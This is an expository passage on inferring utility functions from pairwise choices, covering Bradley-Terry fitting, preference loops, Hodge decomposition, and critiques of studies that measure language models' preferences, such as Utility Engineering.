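Even when there is no loop, counting wins can also rank an option below one it usually beats. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, option A is worth 10 on 60% of occasions and 0 otherwise, option B is worth 3 on 90% of occasions and 1 otherwise, and option C is always worth 2. The person chooses A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 90% of the time. A usually beats both other options and has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C). But the model ranks B first, because B's win rates add up to 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 and A's add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

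### Ten items and one reversed choice

Wider loops arise if an agent choosing between pairs of items numbered 0 to 9 always picks the higher number, except that it picks 3 over 7. This one reversal creates three loops of three items, because 7 beats 4, 5 and 6, and each of those beats 3.

Without the reversal, each item would have as many wins as its number. The reversal gives item 3 an extra win and takes one from item 7, so items 3 and 4 tie at four wins, and items 6 and 7 tie at six. By the argument above, the model must give the two items in each tie the same score.

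We can calculate the scores of items 3 to 7 from their comparisons with each other, for reasons that will become clear below. Let items 3 and 4 have a score of −s, item 5 a score of 0, and items 6 and 7 a score of s. Within the group, item 7 beats 4, 5 and 6 and loses to 3, so it has three wins. Its predicted wins are ½ against item 6, S(s) against item 5, and S(2s) against each of items 3 and 4. Setting

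½ + S(s) + 2S(2s) = 3

gives s ≈ 1.01, and the other four items' wins then match as well.

| Item | Wins against all nine others | Wins within the group | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | −1.01 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | −1.01 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 1.01 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | 1.01 |

These scores describe the agent poorly. It always chooses 3 over 7, but the model predicts that it will choose 7 with a probability of 88%. The agent also always chooses 7 over 6 and 4 over 3, but the model gives each of these choices a probability of 50%. Kirchner's idea that the squashed items are hard to tell apart therefore fits the loop between 3 and 4, where the agent's choices vary, but not this loop, where it always makes the same choice for each pair. The scores here are close only because one reversed choice evened out the win counts.

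If the agent instead chose 3 over 7 only half the time, the five scores would be about −2.0, −1.3, 0, 1.3 and 2.0. The group's scores would still span a limited range, but their order would be intact.

The ties also depend on which other items are on the list. Suppose we add an item 7.5, which the agent ranks between 7 and 8, except that it chooses 3 over 7.5 too. Item 3 now has five wins and item 4 still has four, so the model puts 3 above 4, even though the agent still always chooses 4 over 3.

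Kirchner wondered how inconsistent preferences could become before no utility function could be inferred from them. A reader answered that there is no such point, because some utility function always fits best, however badly. Kirchner then suggested comparing the fit with coin tosses, which have an average loss of 0.69. A utility function does no better than coin tosses on the loop among vanilla, chocolate and mint. Each flavour has one win, so all three scores are equal and the loss is exactly 0.69. In the ten-item example, the average loss can fall to about 0.11 over all 45 pairs, and to 0.51 over the ten pairs within items 3 to 7. Most of the agent's choices are easy to predict, and nearly all the loss comes from those ten pairs.

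### Scores that never stop growing

The five scores in the table are finite, but the full list of ten items has no best set of scores. The agent always chooses 9 over every other item, so raising the score of 9 always lowers the loss, which approaches a lower limit without reaching it.

Lester Ford showed in 1957 when this happens. As Butler and Whelan state his condition, finite scores exist unless we can divide the items into two groups such that the first won every comparison with the second. Equivalently, there must be a chain of wins from every item to every other item. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) states that the scores are then unique, up to a constant added to all of them, and that Zermelo's original algorithm finds them from any starting point. *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025)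 notes that no method of maximising the likelihood can converge when the condition fails.

The condition fails whenever some item has won or lost all its comparisons (Yan, 2014, *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*). In the 2008 National Football League season, for example, the Detroit Lions lost every game. The model therefore never has finite scores for a perfectly consistent agent with a single favourite. But if our agent chose 0 over 9, there would be a chain of wins between any two of the ten items, and all ten scores would be finite.

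This happens because the scores measure utility in units of noise. Benavoli proves that the model with normal errors becomes a model of perfectly consistent choice as σ shrinks to zero. An agent that never errs has no noise, so any difference in utility is infinitely large in those units.

When the condition fails, the items fall into groups. Within a group, chains of wins connect every item to every other in both directions, and the scores are finite. Butler and Whelan show that the fitted probabilities are 0 or 1 between groups whose order the data determine. Our ten items form six groups: 0, 1, 2, the five items from 3 to 7, 8, and 9. In the limit, comparisons between groups don't affect the scores within them, so we could fit items 3 to 7 separately.

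A common repair is to add a fictitious fraction of a win, ε, to both sides of every pair that was compared. Yan illustrates this with four objects. Object 1 beat object 2 in two comparisons out of three, object 4 beat object 3 in two out of three, and object 1 beat object 4 in their only meeting. An object's strength is e raised to the power of its score, so the ratio of two strengths gives the odds that the first object beats the second. As ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, the ratio of object 1's strength to object 4's rises from 11 to about 100 to about 1,000. The ratio of object 1's strength to object 2's stays close to 2, because the data determine the gap within each pair. The researcher's choice of ε determines the size of the gap between the pairs.

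Kirchner used no such repair, so the length of training played the same role. Plain gradient descent moves the scores in small steps in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest. Under this method, a gap that no choice contradicts grows at a rate roughly proportional to e^(−gap), so each extra unit takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. Continuing from 20,000 to 250,000 steps adds about 2.5 to each such gap.

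Rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1 makes the looped items look even closer together, and how close depends on when training stops. With consistent choices and equal steps, items 3 to 7 would take up four ninths of the scale, or 44%. With the loop, they span only 2.02 units, while the five gaps elsewhere (0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to the group, the group to 8, and 8 to 9) keep growing as training continues. The group takes up about 7% of the scale when each of these gaps reaches 5, and about 4% when each reaches 10. With endless training, its share would shrink towards zero.

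### Where the equal steps come from

The equal steps that Kirchner found with consistent choices come from the training, not from the agent, because such choices reveal only the order of the items. A gap between neighbours grows at a rate proportional to e^(−gap), so small gaps grow faster than large ones and catch up. If we keep a table with one score for each item and adjust it by gradient descent, the scores approach the maximum-margin solution. Among all sets of scores with the same sum of squares, this is the set whose smallest gap is as large as possible.

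For a consistent ranking, this solution has exactly equal steps. If we fix the smallest gap between neighbours at 1, the solution is the set of scores with the smallest sum of squares. We can centre the scores on zero, since this can only reduce the sum. For ten centred scores, the sum of squares is one tenth of the sum of the squared differences over all pairs. Items k places apart must differ by at least k, so every squared difference is smallest when each step is exactly 1.

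The scores approach equal steps slowly, and only in relative terms. With ten items, the gaps at the two ends stay about 1 unit larger than the middle gap however long training lasts, but this difference becomes smaller relative to the gaps as they all grow. The result is less exact for a neural network, because training changes the network's weights instead of changing the scores directly, but Kirchner's roughly equal steps are about what we would expect.

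### How the choice of questions affects the answer

The win-count rule requires every pair to come up equally often. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a result that holds without this condition. Let p be the true probability that a person chooses A over B, and q the probability that the model gives to the same choice. The divergence

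p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

is the extra loss, on average, from predicting q when the truth is p. It is zero when p and q are equal. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model minimises the average of this divergence over all pairs, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

If a Bradley-Terry model matches the person's choices exactly, fitting recovers the right probability for every pair that came up, however the pairs are weighted. Such a model exists only if the odds multiply along chains. For example, if the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, they must be 6 to 1 for A over C. Looped majorities always violate this condition, because multiplying better-than-even odds can't give worse-than-even odds.

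Kirchner's second condition violates it too, although the agent has a consistent ranking. If the agent inverts 10% of its choices at random, the odds are 9 to 1 for every pair, but they should be 81 to 1 for items two ranks apart. For ten items, the closest model gives the better of the two middle items a 62% chance against the other, and gives item 9 more than a 99% chance against item 0. The true figure is 90% in both cases. The network still found the right order because item k wins an average of 0.9 + 0.8k of its nine comparisons, which increases with k.

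When no model matches the choices, the ranking can depend on how often we ask about each pair, even if the person's preferences stay the same. Suppose someone always chooses vanilla over chocolate, chocolate over mint and mint over vanilla. If we ask about each pair equally often, the three flavours tie. If we ask about vanilla and chocolate twice as often as the other pairs, the scores are about 0.42 for vanilla, 0 for mint and −0.42 for chocolate. If we ask about chocolate and mint twice as often instead, chocolate comes first, vanilla second and mint last.

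The ten-item example is just as sensitive. If we never ask about 3 and 7, there is no loop in the data and nothing is squashed. If we ask about that pair three times as often as any other, items 3, 5 and 7 tie, with item 4 below them and item 6 above. If we ask even more often, item 3 moves above item 7.

Pukdee and colleagues also ran a simulation with 16 items. They started from choice probabilities that fit a Bradley-Terry model and altered them so that no such model could match them, while leaving the closest model unchanged. They then trained networks on up to 131,072 comparisons from each version. The learned scores approached those of the closest model, with a typical error of 0.10 on the original data and 0.07 on the altered data. But the average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points on the original data and only to 6.6 points on the altered data. More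 data brings the scores closer to those of the closest model, but it cannot make that model match the altered probabilities.

### Why use a neural network?

Two of Kirchner's readers asked why he had used a neural network. One pointed out that with so few items it would be easier to store each item's utility in a table, which can represent any utility function. The other asked what a network could do that something like the Elo system could not. The Elo system raises a chess player's rating after a win and lowers it after a loss.

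Kirchner agreed that a network was overkill for his example, and said he had wanted to show the connection with how researchers usually learn preferences. But he argued that a network can generalise by estimating a new item's utility from its similarity to items it has already seen, whereas a new chess player starts with a standard rating, such as 1,500.

This is an advantage when the descriptions of the items carry information about them, as the text of a chatbot's answer does. It played no part in Kirchner's experiment, because he represented the items by vectors at right angles to each other. Every pair of items was therefore equally similar, and the network could not generalise from one item to another. A table would have worked as well, and its behaviour in training would have been easier to analyse.

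Even with informative descriptions, how well a model generalises depends on which comparisons it is trained on. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public collections of preferences between texts, then tested them all on general-purpose questions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback agreed with the test labels 82% of the time. Two models trained on safety-focused collections agreed 74% and 75% of the time, although the gaps between their scores were nearly as large as the UltraFeedback model's. The model trained on the remaining collection, SHP, had smaller gaps but reached 78%, and by the researchers' measure its comparisons covered the test questions best. The test labels came from another reward model, so these figures measure agreement with that model and not directly with people.

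## Do the gaps in a fitted scale show how much better one option is?

Kirchner hoped to replace the lottery questions for similar outcomes with a measure of how often people confuse them. In a footnote, he guessed that the difference in utility would be proportional to the probability of confusing their order. That is backwards, because a bigger difference should mean less confusion. A corrected version works in the Bradley-Terry model, where the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better option. For a small gap d, the probability of choosing the better option is about ½ + d/4, so someone who chooses it 55% of the time has a gap of about 0.2, and someone who chooses it 60% of the time has a gap of about 0.4. But these gaps measure differences in utility only if the person's errors follow the form the model assumes.

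### What the choice probabilities must satisfy

A Bradley-Terry model can match a person's choices exactly only if, for any three options A, B and C, the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of choosing A over B times the odds of choosing B over C. The log odds then add up like distances along a line.

If the product rule holds, consistent scores exist, but they may have nothing to do with strength of preference. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the rule holds whenever the winner and loser of each comparison come independently from two sources. For example, a developer might have one program write good answers and another write bad ones, and always label the first program's answer as preferred. An answer's score is then the natural logarithm of the first program's probability of writing it divided by the second's. If the first program is 8 times as likely to write an answer, the answer's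 score is about 2.08, whether it is slightly better than the others or far better.

The product rule also assumes a logistic curve. In 1958 the economist Gérard Debreu gave a condition that allows any increasing curve. Let P(A, B) be the probability of choosing A over B, and let P(A, A) be ½. Debreu's quadruple condition is that, for any four options,

P(A, B) ≥ P(C, D) exactly when P(A, C) ≥ P(B, D).

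To see why this is necessary, suppose the probability depends only on the difference in utility and increases with it. The first inequality then means that u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D). Rearranging gives u(A) − u(C) ≥ u(B) − u(D), so the second inequality holds.

Debreu also proved a converse. If the condition holds and the set of options is rich enough for choice probabilities to vary without jumps, then there are utilities whose differences have the same order as the probabilities. Like VNM utilities, these are fixed except for their zero point and unit, but that doesn't mean the two scales are the same.

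### Errors that ignore distance

Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C, but chooses the lower-ranked option 10% of the time, whichever pair we ask about. Like the choices of Kirchner's error-prone agent, these choices break the product rule. They also fail the quadruple condition. Since P(A, B) and P(A, C) are both 0.9, the condition requires P(A, A) ≥ P(B, C), but P(A, A) is 0.5 and P(B, C) is 0.9.

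We can still fit a Bradley-Terry model. A wins an average of 1.8 of its two comparisons, so the gap g between neighbours must satisfy

S(g) + S(2g) = 1.8,

which gives g ≈ 1.63. The model predicts that the person will choose the better of two neighbours 84% of the time, and A over C 96% of the time, instead of 90% for both.

The fitted scale puts B exactly halfway between A and C, but the person would give the same answers if the utilities of A, B and C were 100, 99 and 0, or 100, 1 and 0. So the equal gaps come from the model. The size of a gap also depends on what else is on the list. If we ask only about A and B, the gap between them is log 9, or about 2.20. In the ten-item version of this example, the gap between the two middle items was only about 0.5.

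Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use a model that allows for such errors. With probability α, the choice is a coin toss, and otherwise it follows the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A, B) = α/2 + (1 − α) S(score of A − score of B).

If α is 0.2, this probability approaches 90% as the gap grows, so the model can match our person's choices as closely as we like by making both gaps very large. The fit no longer gives a gap of 1.63 or any other finite gap, because the answers contain no information about distance.

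### A trip and the same trip plus one dollar

In a classic counterexample, a person finds it hard to choose between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, and picks each half the time. If we offer them Paris or Paris plus a dollar, they always take the dollar. But a dollar hardly changes the value of a holiday, so they still choose about evenly between Paris plus a dollar and Rome.

By the product rule, the odds of choosing Paris plus a dollar over Rome should be infinite, because they equal the odds of Paris plus a dollar over Paris (infinite) times the odds of Paris over Rome (even). A different curve wouldn't remove the conflict. Paris plus a dollar beats Paris more reliably than it beats Rome, so Rome should have a higher utility than Paris, but the person chooses evenly between Paris and Rome, which implies that their utilities are equal.

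The rule fails because the errors are not independent. A person who overestimates the pleasures of Paris overestimates them equally in both versions of the trip, so the error cancels. Suppose A is better than B by Δ, the errors have standard deviation σ, and the correlation between them is ρ. Then

P(A, B) = Φ(Δ / (σ√(2(1 − ρ)))).

If Δ is a tenth of σ, the person chooses A 53% of the time when the errors are independent, 76% when the correlation is 0.99, and virtually always when it is 0.9999. The same difference in utility can therefore produce almost any rate of confusion.

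This is a serious problem for Kirchner's conjecture, which he limited to similar options. Options can be similar because they are worth about the same or because they share most of their parts. In the second case, the errors largely cancel, so people can reliably choose the better option even if it is only slightly better.

### Choice noise and lotteries

A scale fitted to choice noise measures how reliably an agent picks the better of two options, while a scale fitted to lotteries measures what risks the agent would take to get it. In the holiday example, we can set staying at home at 0 and the Paris trip plus a dollar at 1. Suppose the person values the trip at $2,000 and is willing to take fair gambles of this size. They are then indifferent between the plain trip and a 99.95% chance of getting the trip plus a dollar and otherwise staying at home, so the plain trip has a utility of 0.9995.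 On this scale, the gap between staying at home and the plain trip is 2,000 times the gap between the plain trip and the trip plus a dollar. On the choice-noise scale, both gaps are infinite, because the person never chooses the worse option in either pair.

The two scales agree if the person's errors are added to VNM utility itself, are independent between options, and have the same spread for every option. The scores are then VNM utilities measured in units of that spread.

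Choices can follow the product rule perfectly even if errors are not added to VNM utility. Suppose someone judges sums of money by their ratio, and therefore confuses $10 with $11 as often as $1,000 with $1,100. The fitted scores will be proportional to the logarithm of the amount, which puts $100 halfway between $10 and $1,000. But if the same person values gambles at their average winnings, $100 is only 9% of the way from $10 to $1,000 in VNM utility. Both scales rank the sums the same way, and choices between sure sums can't show which one the person uses for gambles.

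To find out, we have to include lotteries among the options. If the two scales agree, an even chance of $10 or $1,000 will get a score halfway between the scores of those two sums.

### Testing language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Safety ran this kind of test on language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and told them to answer only "A" or "B". In the NeurIPS version of the paper, they asked about each selected pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

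They fitted a normal-error model that gives each outcome its own mean utility, μ, and its own variance, σ²:

P(A, B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B))).

Because the variances can differ, the same gap can produce different rates of confusion. If two means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the language model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time. If the variances add up to 9, it does so only 63% of the time. Letting the variances differ is more realistic than Kirchner's single σ, but then the rate of confusion between two outcomes no longer determines the gap by itself.

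With 500 outcomes, their default is to ask about roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs. After a random start, they mostly choose pairs whose estimated utilities are close. These pairs are the most informative for measuring gaps, because if a language model always chooses an asteroid-free future over an asteroid strike, we learn only that the gap is large. But long distances on the scale are then mostly sums of short ones, and adding up short distances fails when the chance of an error doesn't depend on how far apart the options are.

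The fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's majority choice in 92.0% of pairs not used for fitting, against 50.3% for random answers. This is good evidence for the ranking, but it isn't evidence about the size of the gaps. A prediction is correct if the outcome with the higher utility is the one chosen more often, so stretching or squashing the scale without changing the order would not affect the accuracy.

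Loops became rarer as the language models became more capable. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a loop. But loops can still be common among similar outcomes when the overall rate is low. In the earlier example with ten items and one reversed choice, only 3 of the 120 triples (2.5%) are loops, but all three lie among items 3 to 7, where they make up 30% of the triples.

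Some of the apparent confusion also wasn't random. When two outcomes were close, GPT-4o often answered "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B". Averaging over the two orders turns either habit into an even split. Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models express indifference this way when they have to choose, and averaging did improve the predictions. But if a language model does this for every pair whose gap is below some threshold, it is like a person who can't taste one grain of sugar, and its choices don't show how large those gaps are.

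### Do the language models value lotteries at their average?

Mazeika and colleagues then included lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. The gap between the two was smaller for more capable language models, with a correlation of −0.87 between the gap and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The trend was weaker (−0.68) for lotteries with unstated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election. The utility of that outcome should equal the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances.

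This is evidence that the two scales agree more closely as language models improve, at least for these outcomes. But the plotted errors for lotteries with stated probabilities fall only from about 1 to about 0.3, on a scale where utilities run from roughly −3 to 3. If 500 outcomes are spread over those 6 units, neighbours are about 0.012 apart on average. An error of 0.3 is small enough to distinguish outcomes with very different utilities, but far too large to show that the scale gets the gaps between similar outcomes right, which are the gaps Kirchner wanted to measure.

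The utilities of quantities raise the same doubt as the example with sums of money. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility of N units of a good, such as N lives saved, often fits the curve a log(N) + b. On a lottery scale, this would mean that a language model is indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000, although the gamble saves 505 on average. On a choice-noise scale, it could mean only that the model tells numbers apart by their ratio. Having the model choose between lotteries over numbers of lives would settle which reading is right.

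Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities barely changed with temperature (correlations above 0.99). Temperature controls how random a language model's answers are. For a choice between two answers, halving it squares the odds, so 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1. This doubles every gap in log odds but doesn't change the ratios between gaps. We would therefore expect a high correlation whether or not the gaps measure strength of preference.

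### Exchange rates and framing

The most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. This figure is the number of American lives at which GPT-4o is indifferent between them and one Japanese life. Stretching the fitted scale without changing the order would leave the figure the same, so it doesn't depend on what the gaps mean.

The exchange rates between lives depend on how the question is worded. A reader who reran the experiment pointed out that the original question asks which of two pieces of news is better, without making clear that choosing one group means the other group dies. When he spelled this out, the rate fell from 6.2 to 1.7 for American and Japanese lives, and from 5.9 to 1.4 for Christian and atheist lives. He also noticed that the fitted utilities sometimes put $600,000 above $800,000, an order he did not expect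 the model to choose if asked directly.

One of the paper's authors replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities should differ. He also said that letting the language models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, and he agreed that the models have no single utility function. This concession matters because an exchange rate that changes with the wording, or with whether the model reasons first, can't be used to predict what the model would do in a new situation.

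*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a language model's ranking of countries also changes with the context in which the model is deployed. To compare utilities between contexts, the paper sets the utility of "no change" at 0 in each one. This fixes the zero point but not the unit. If one context makes the model's answers more random, every gap between utilities will shrink, even if the model would accept the same risks.

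### Replications and further tests

The ranking has held up well in a replication. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer language models and four kinds of outcome: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% in each of the 28 combinations of model and outcome type. However, the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

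Mazeika and colleagues found some connection between fitted utilities and behaviour. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest language models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But these questions were hypothetical. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes such stated preferences from those a model reveals by choosing between real tasks, and cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences.

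Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single noisy scale could explain the choices. They gave seven language models 50 items in each of four tasks: picking the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. If every item has a fixed score and all errors are independent with the same distribution, choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the more frequent of those two wins. In nearly all cases, the models violated this condition more than noise could explain, and the violations remained when the researchers kept the wording and order of the question fixed.

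Unequal variances can produce the same violations, so this result alone doesn't refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues used. Suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. The first beats the second 84% of the time and the second beats the third 60% of the time, but the first beats the third only 69% of the time. Majority loops are stronger evidence against the model, because with independent normal errors the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found such loops. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

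Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model has several consistent rankings and draws one of them for each answer, much as Regenwetter's adviser ranks meeting places differently on different days. This mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of language model and task, the mixture had effectively only one ranking, so several rankings can't be the whole explanation.

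Where a mixture of rankings is the right explanation, the fitted gaps reflect how often the model uses each ranking, not how much better one option is. A language model that follows one ranking 90% of the time and its exact reverse 10% of the time will choose the item favored by the first ranking 90% of the time in every pair, like the person who ticks the wrong box. If it uses the two rankings equally often, every gap is zero, even if each ranking involves strong preferences.

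Another way to test the gaps is to measure them in money. If a language model estimates that a person would pay $30 for a lamp and $50 for a chair, it should also estimate that they would pay $20 to exchange the lamp for the chair. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) developed statistical tests for such mismatches and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the language models' answers.

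## Can preferences be split exactly into a utility function and a cyclic remainder?

Preferences can be split exactly into a utility function and a cyclic remainder if we know how strongly the person prefers each option to the others. Jiang and colleagues use the Hodge decomposition, a theorem from geometry, to split any set of preference strengths into two parts. One part consists of differences between scores, as a utility function would give. The other part is entirely cyclic. The split is unique, but the cyclic part is usually above zero even when the person's choices contain no cycles.

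### Finding the scores

Let Yᵢⱼ be the strength of the person's preference for option i over option j. It is negative if they prefer j, so Yⱼᵢ = −Yᵢⱼ. We want scores whose differences are as close as possible to these strengths, so we minimise the sum of

(Yᵢⱼ − (sᵢ − sⱼ))²

over all the pairs that the person has compared.

At the minimum, the errors for each option must add up to zero, because otherwise we could improve the fit by moving that option's score slightly. If the person has compared all n options equally often and we set the average score to zero, this gives

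sᵢ = (Yᵢ₁ + Yᵢ₂ + … + Yᵢₙ) / n,

where Yᵢᵢ counts as zero. An option's score is therefore the average of its row in the table of strengths. If every strength is 1 or −1, the score is the option's wins minus its losses, divided by n. The order is then the order of win counts, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

After we subtract the part of the preferences explained by the fitted scores, the remainder is like water circulating in pipes, with as much flowing into each option as out of it. Any such flow is a sum of loops. Fitting scores to the remainder would give every option a score of zero. The total squared strength of the original preferences is therefore the sum of the totals for the two parts, so we can calculate what share of it is cyclic.

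The method needs a measure of preference strength, and Jiang and colleagues list several. For film ratings, strength could be the average difference in stars, or the share of viewers who prefer one film minus the share who prefer the other. It could also be the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over the other. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2017) explain in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* that this last choice corresponds to the Bradley-Terry model. The remainder is then zero exactly when the odds multiply along chains, so that, for example, the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C.

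Xu and colleagues also separate out the habit of favouring whichever option comes first, which GPT-4o showed. We can ask the question in both orders and record how strongly the person favours the first option each time. Half the sum of the two numbers measures the habit, and half the difference measures the preference.

### Three examples

Suppose a person prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to mint and mint to vanilla, each with a strength of 1. Every flavour has one win and one loss, so all three scores are zero and the preference is entirely cyclic.

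If the person instead prefers vanilla to mint, the choices form a consistent ranking, and the scores are 2/3 for vanilla, 0 for chocolate and −2/3 for mint.

| Preference | Strength | Score difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla over chocolate | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Chocolate over mint | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Vanilla over mint | 1 | 4/3 | −1/3 |

The remainder is a weak loop in which vanilla beats chocolate, chocolate beats mint and mint beats vanilla, each with a strength of 1/3. It accounts for one ninth of the total squared strength, even though the person's choices contain no loop.

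The agent with ten items, who always picks the higher number except that it picks 3 over 7, gets these scores:

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Without the reversed choice, item 3 would score −0.3 and item 7 would score 0.5, and the other scores would be the same. The reversal moves each of these two scores 0.2 toward the other, so the gap between them is 22% of the scale instead of 44%. This percentage doesn't depend on the length of training, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model.

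With one reversed choice, the remainder is 32% of the squared strength. It would still be 27% if the agent had a perfectly consistent ranking, so most of it does not come from inconsistency.

We can work out how much of the remainder comes from loops. Jiang and colleagues quote a formula by Kendall and Smith that gives the number of three-option loops, N, from the wins and losses. Combining it with the formula for the scores shows that, when all strengths are 1 or −1 and the person has compared every pair, the squared remainder is

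(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 + 8N/n.

For ten items, the first term is 12 and each loop adds 0.8. The agent has three loops, which add 2.4, so the remainder is 14.4 out of a total of 45, or 32%. This is close to the lowest possible value of about 27%, which an agent with no loops would have. That minimum is the first term's share of the total, (n − 2)/(3n), and it rises towards one third as the list grows. An agent that tossed a coin for each of the 45 pairs would have 30 loops and a remainder of 80% on average.

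Since the remainder rises with the number of loops, it is an equally poor guide to the number of errors.

### Strengths that add up

The remainder is zero only if strengths add up along chains. If a person prefers vanilla to chocolate with a strength of 1 and chocolate to mint with a strength of 1, they must prefer vanilla to mint with a strength of 2. The scores would then be 1, 0 and −1 and fit exactly. Transitivity requires only that the person prefer vanilla to mint. With three or more options and every strength equal to 1 or −1, the remainder is never zero.

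Conversely, preferences can contain loops even when the remainder is close to zero. Suppose the gourmets have one loop among three luxuries and another among three kinds of fast food. Each preference within a loop has a strength of 0.1, and they prefer any luxury to any fast food with a strength of 10. Each luxury then scores 5 and each fast food −5, and the remainder is less than 0.01% of the total squared strength. If we record only which food the gourmets prefer, so that every strength is 1 or −1, the remainder is 40%.

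The size of the remainder also depends on how we measure strength, even when the person's choices are the same. Suppose a person's odds are 3 to 1 for A over B, 2 to 1 for B over C and 6 to 1 for A over C. If we use the logarithms of the odds, the remainder is zero. If we use the difference between the two choice probabilities, the strengths are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.71, and the remainder is about half a percent.

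Currencies are a case where the strengths do add up. Jiang and colleagues took the exchange rates between seven currencies from a website in November 2007. One dollar bought 0.6869 euros, one euro bought 0.6974 pounds, and one pound bought 2.0875 dollars. Multiplying the three rates gives 1.000, so nobody could profit by trading around the loop. The logarithms of the rates therefore add up to zero, and each currency's score is the logarithm of its value. Traders have a reason to remove any discrepancy, but the website may also have calculated all its rates from one list of prices, which would guarantee the result.

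### Loops of three and longer loops

Jiang and colleagues split the remainder further. For any three options that the person has compared with one another, the curl is

Yᵢⱼ + Yⱼₖ + Yₖᵢ,

the total strength on a trip from i to j to k and back to i. When all strengths are 1 or −1, the curl is 3 or −3 for a loop and 1 or −1 for a consistent ranking.

If the person has compared every pair, the remainder for i and j is the sum of the curls of all the triples that contain both, divided by n. In the ten-item example, the remainder for item 3 over item 7 is 1 − (−0.1 − 0.3) = 1.4, the largest of any pair. The curls give the same value, since the two items appear together in three loops with a curl of 3 and five consistent triples with a curl of 1, and (3 × 3 + 5 × 1)/10 = 1.4.

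If some comparisons are missing, there can also be a harmonic part, which has a curl of zero in every triple but does not sum to zero around some longer loop. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and we never ask about A and C or about B and D. No three options have all been compared with one another, so the whole remainder is harmonic, and all four scores are zero. Xu and colleagues call such loops a source of "voting or ranking chaos", because leaving out the right comparison can put any option first. For example, A comes first if we leave out the comparison between D and A.

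Jiang and colleagues trust a ranking on a coarse scale only if nearly all the inconsistency is in loops of three, with little in the harmonic part. If the harmonic part is large, even the order of options far apart in the ranking is doubtful.

The size of the harmonic part depends heavily on which questions we ask. If the person in the four-option example also tells us they prefer A to C, the harmonic part disappears. Their preferences have not changed, and the remainder is still 90% of the squared strength, but it is now all curl.

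With sparse data, random mistakes alone can make the harmonic part large. Suppose we ask about 8,500 random pairs of 1,000 outcomes, roughly as many questions as Kirchner's sorting step requires. Linking all the outcomes takes 999 comparisons, and each of the other 7,500 or so closes a loop. But we will have asked about all three pairs in only about 820 triples. At most about 820 of the 7,500 independent loops can therefore contribute to the curl part, so random mistakes will show up mostly in the harmonic part. A large harmonic part would then not mean that the best outcomes are ranked in the wrong place.

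Jiang and colleagues expect harmonic parts to be rare when most pairs have been compared, as in their Netflix film ratings. About 99% of the possible ratings were missing, but more than 99.7% of the film pairs had at least one viewer who had rated both films.

### Football teams and films

*Who's Number 1?*, Austin's introduction to the method, applies it to the 2010 American college football season, in which 120 teams played 683 games. Each game counted as a strength of 1 for the winner. The ranking scores accounted for 48% of the squared strength, the curl part for 42% and the harmonic part for 10%. Austin saw the small harmonic part as a reason for some confidence in the ranking.

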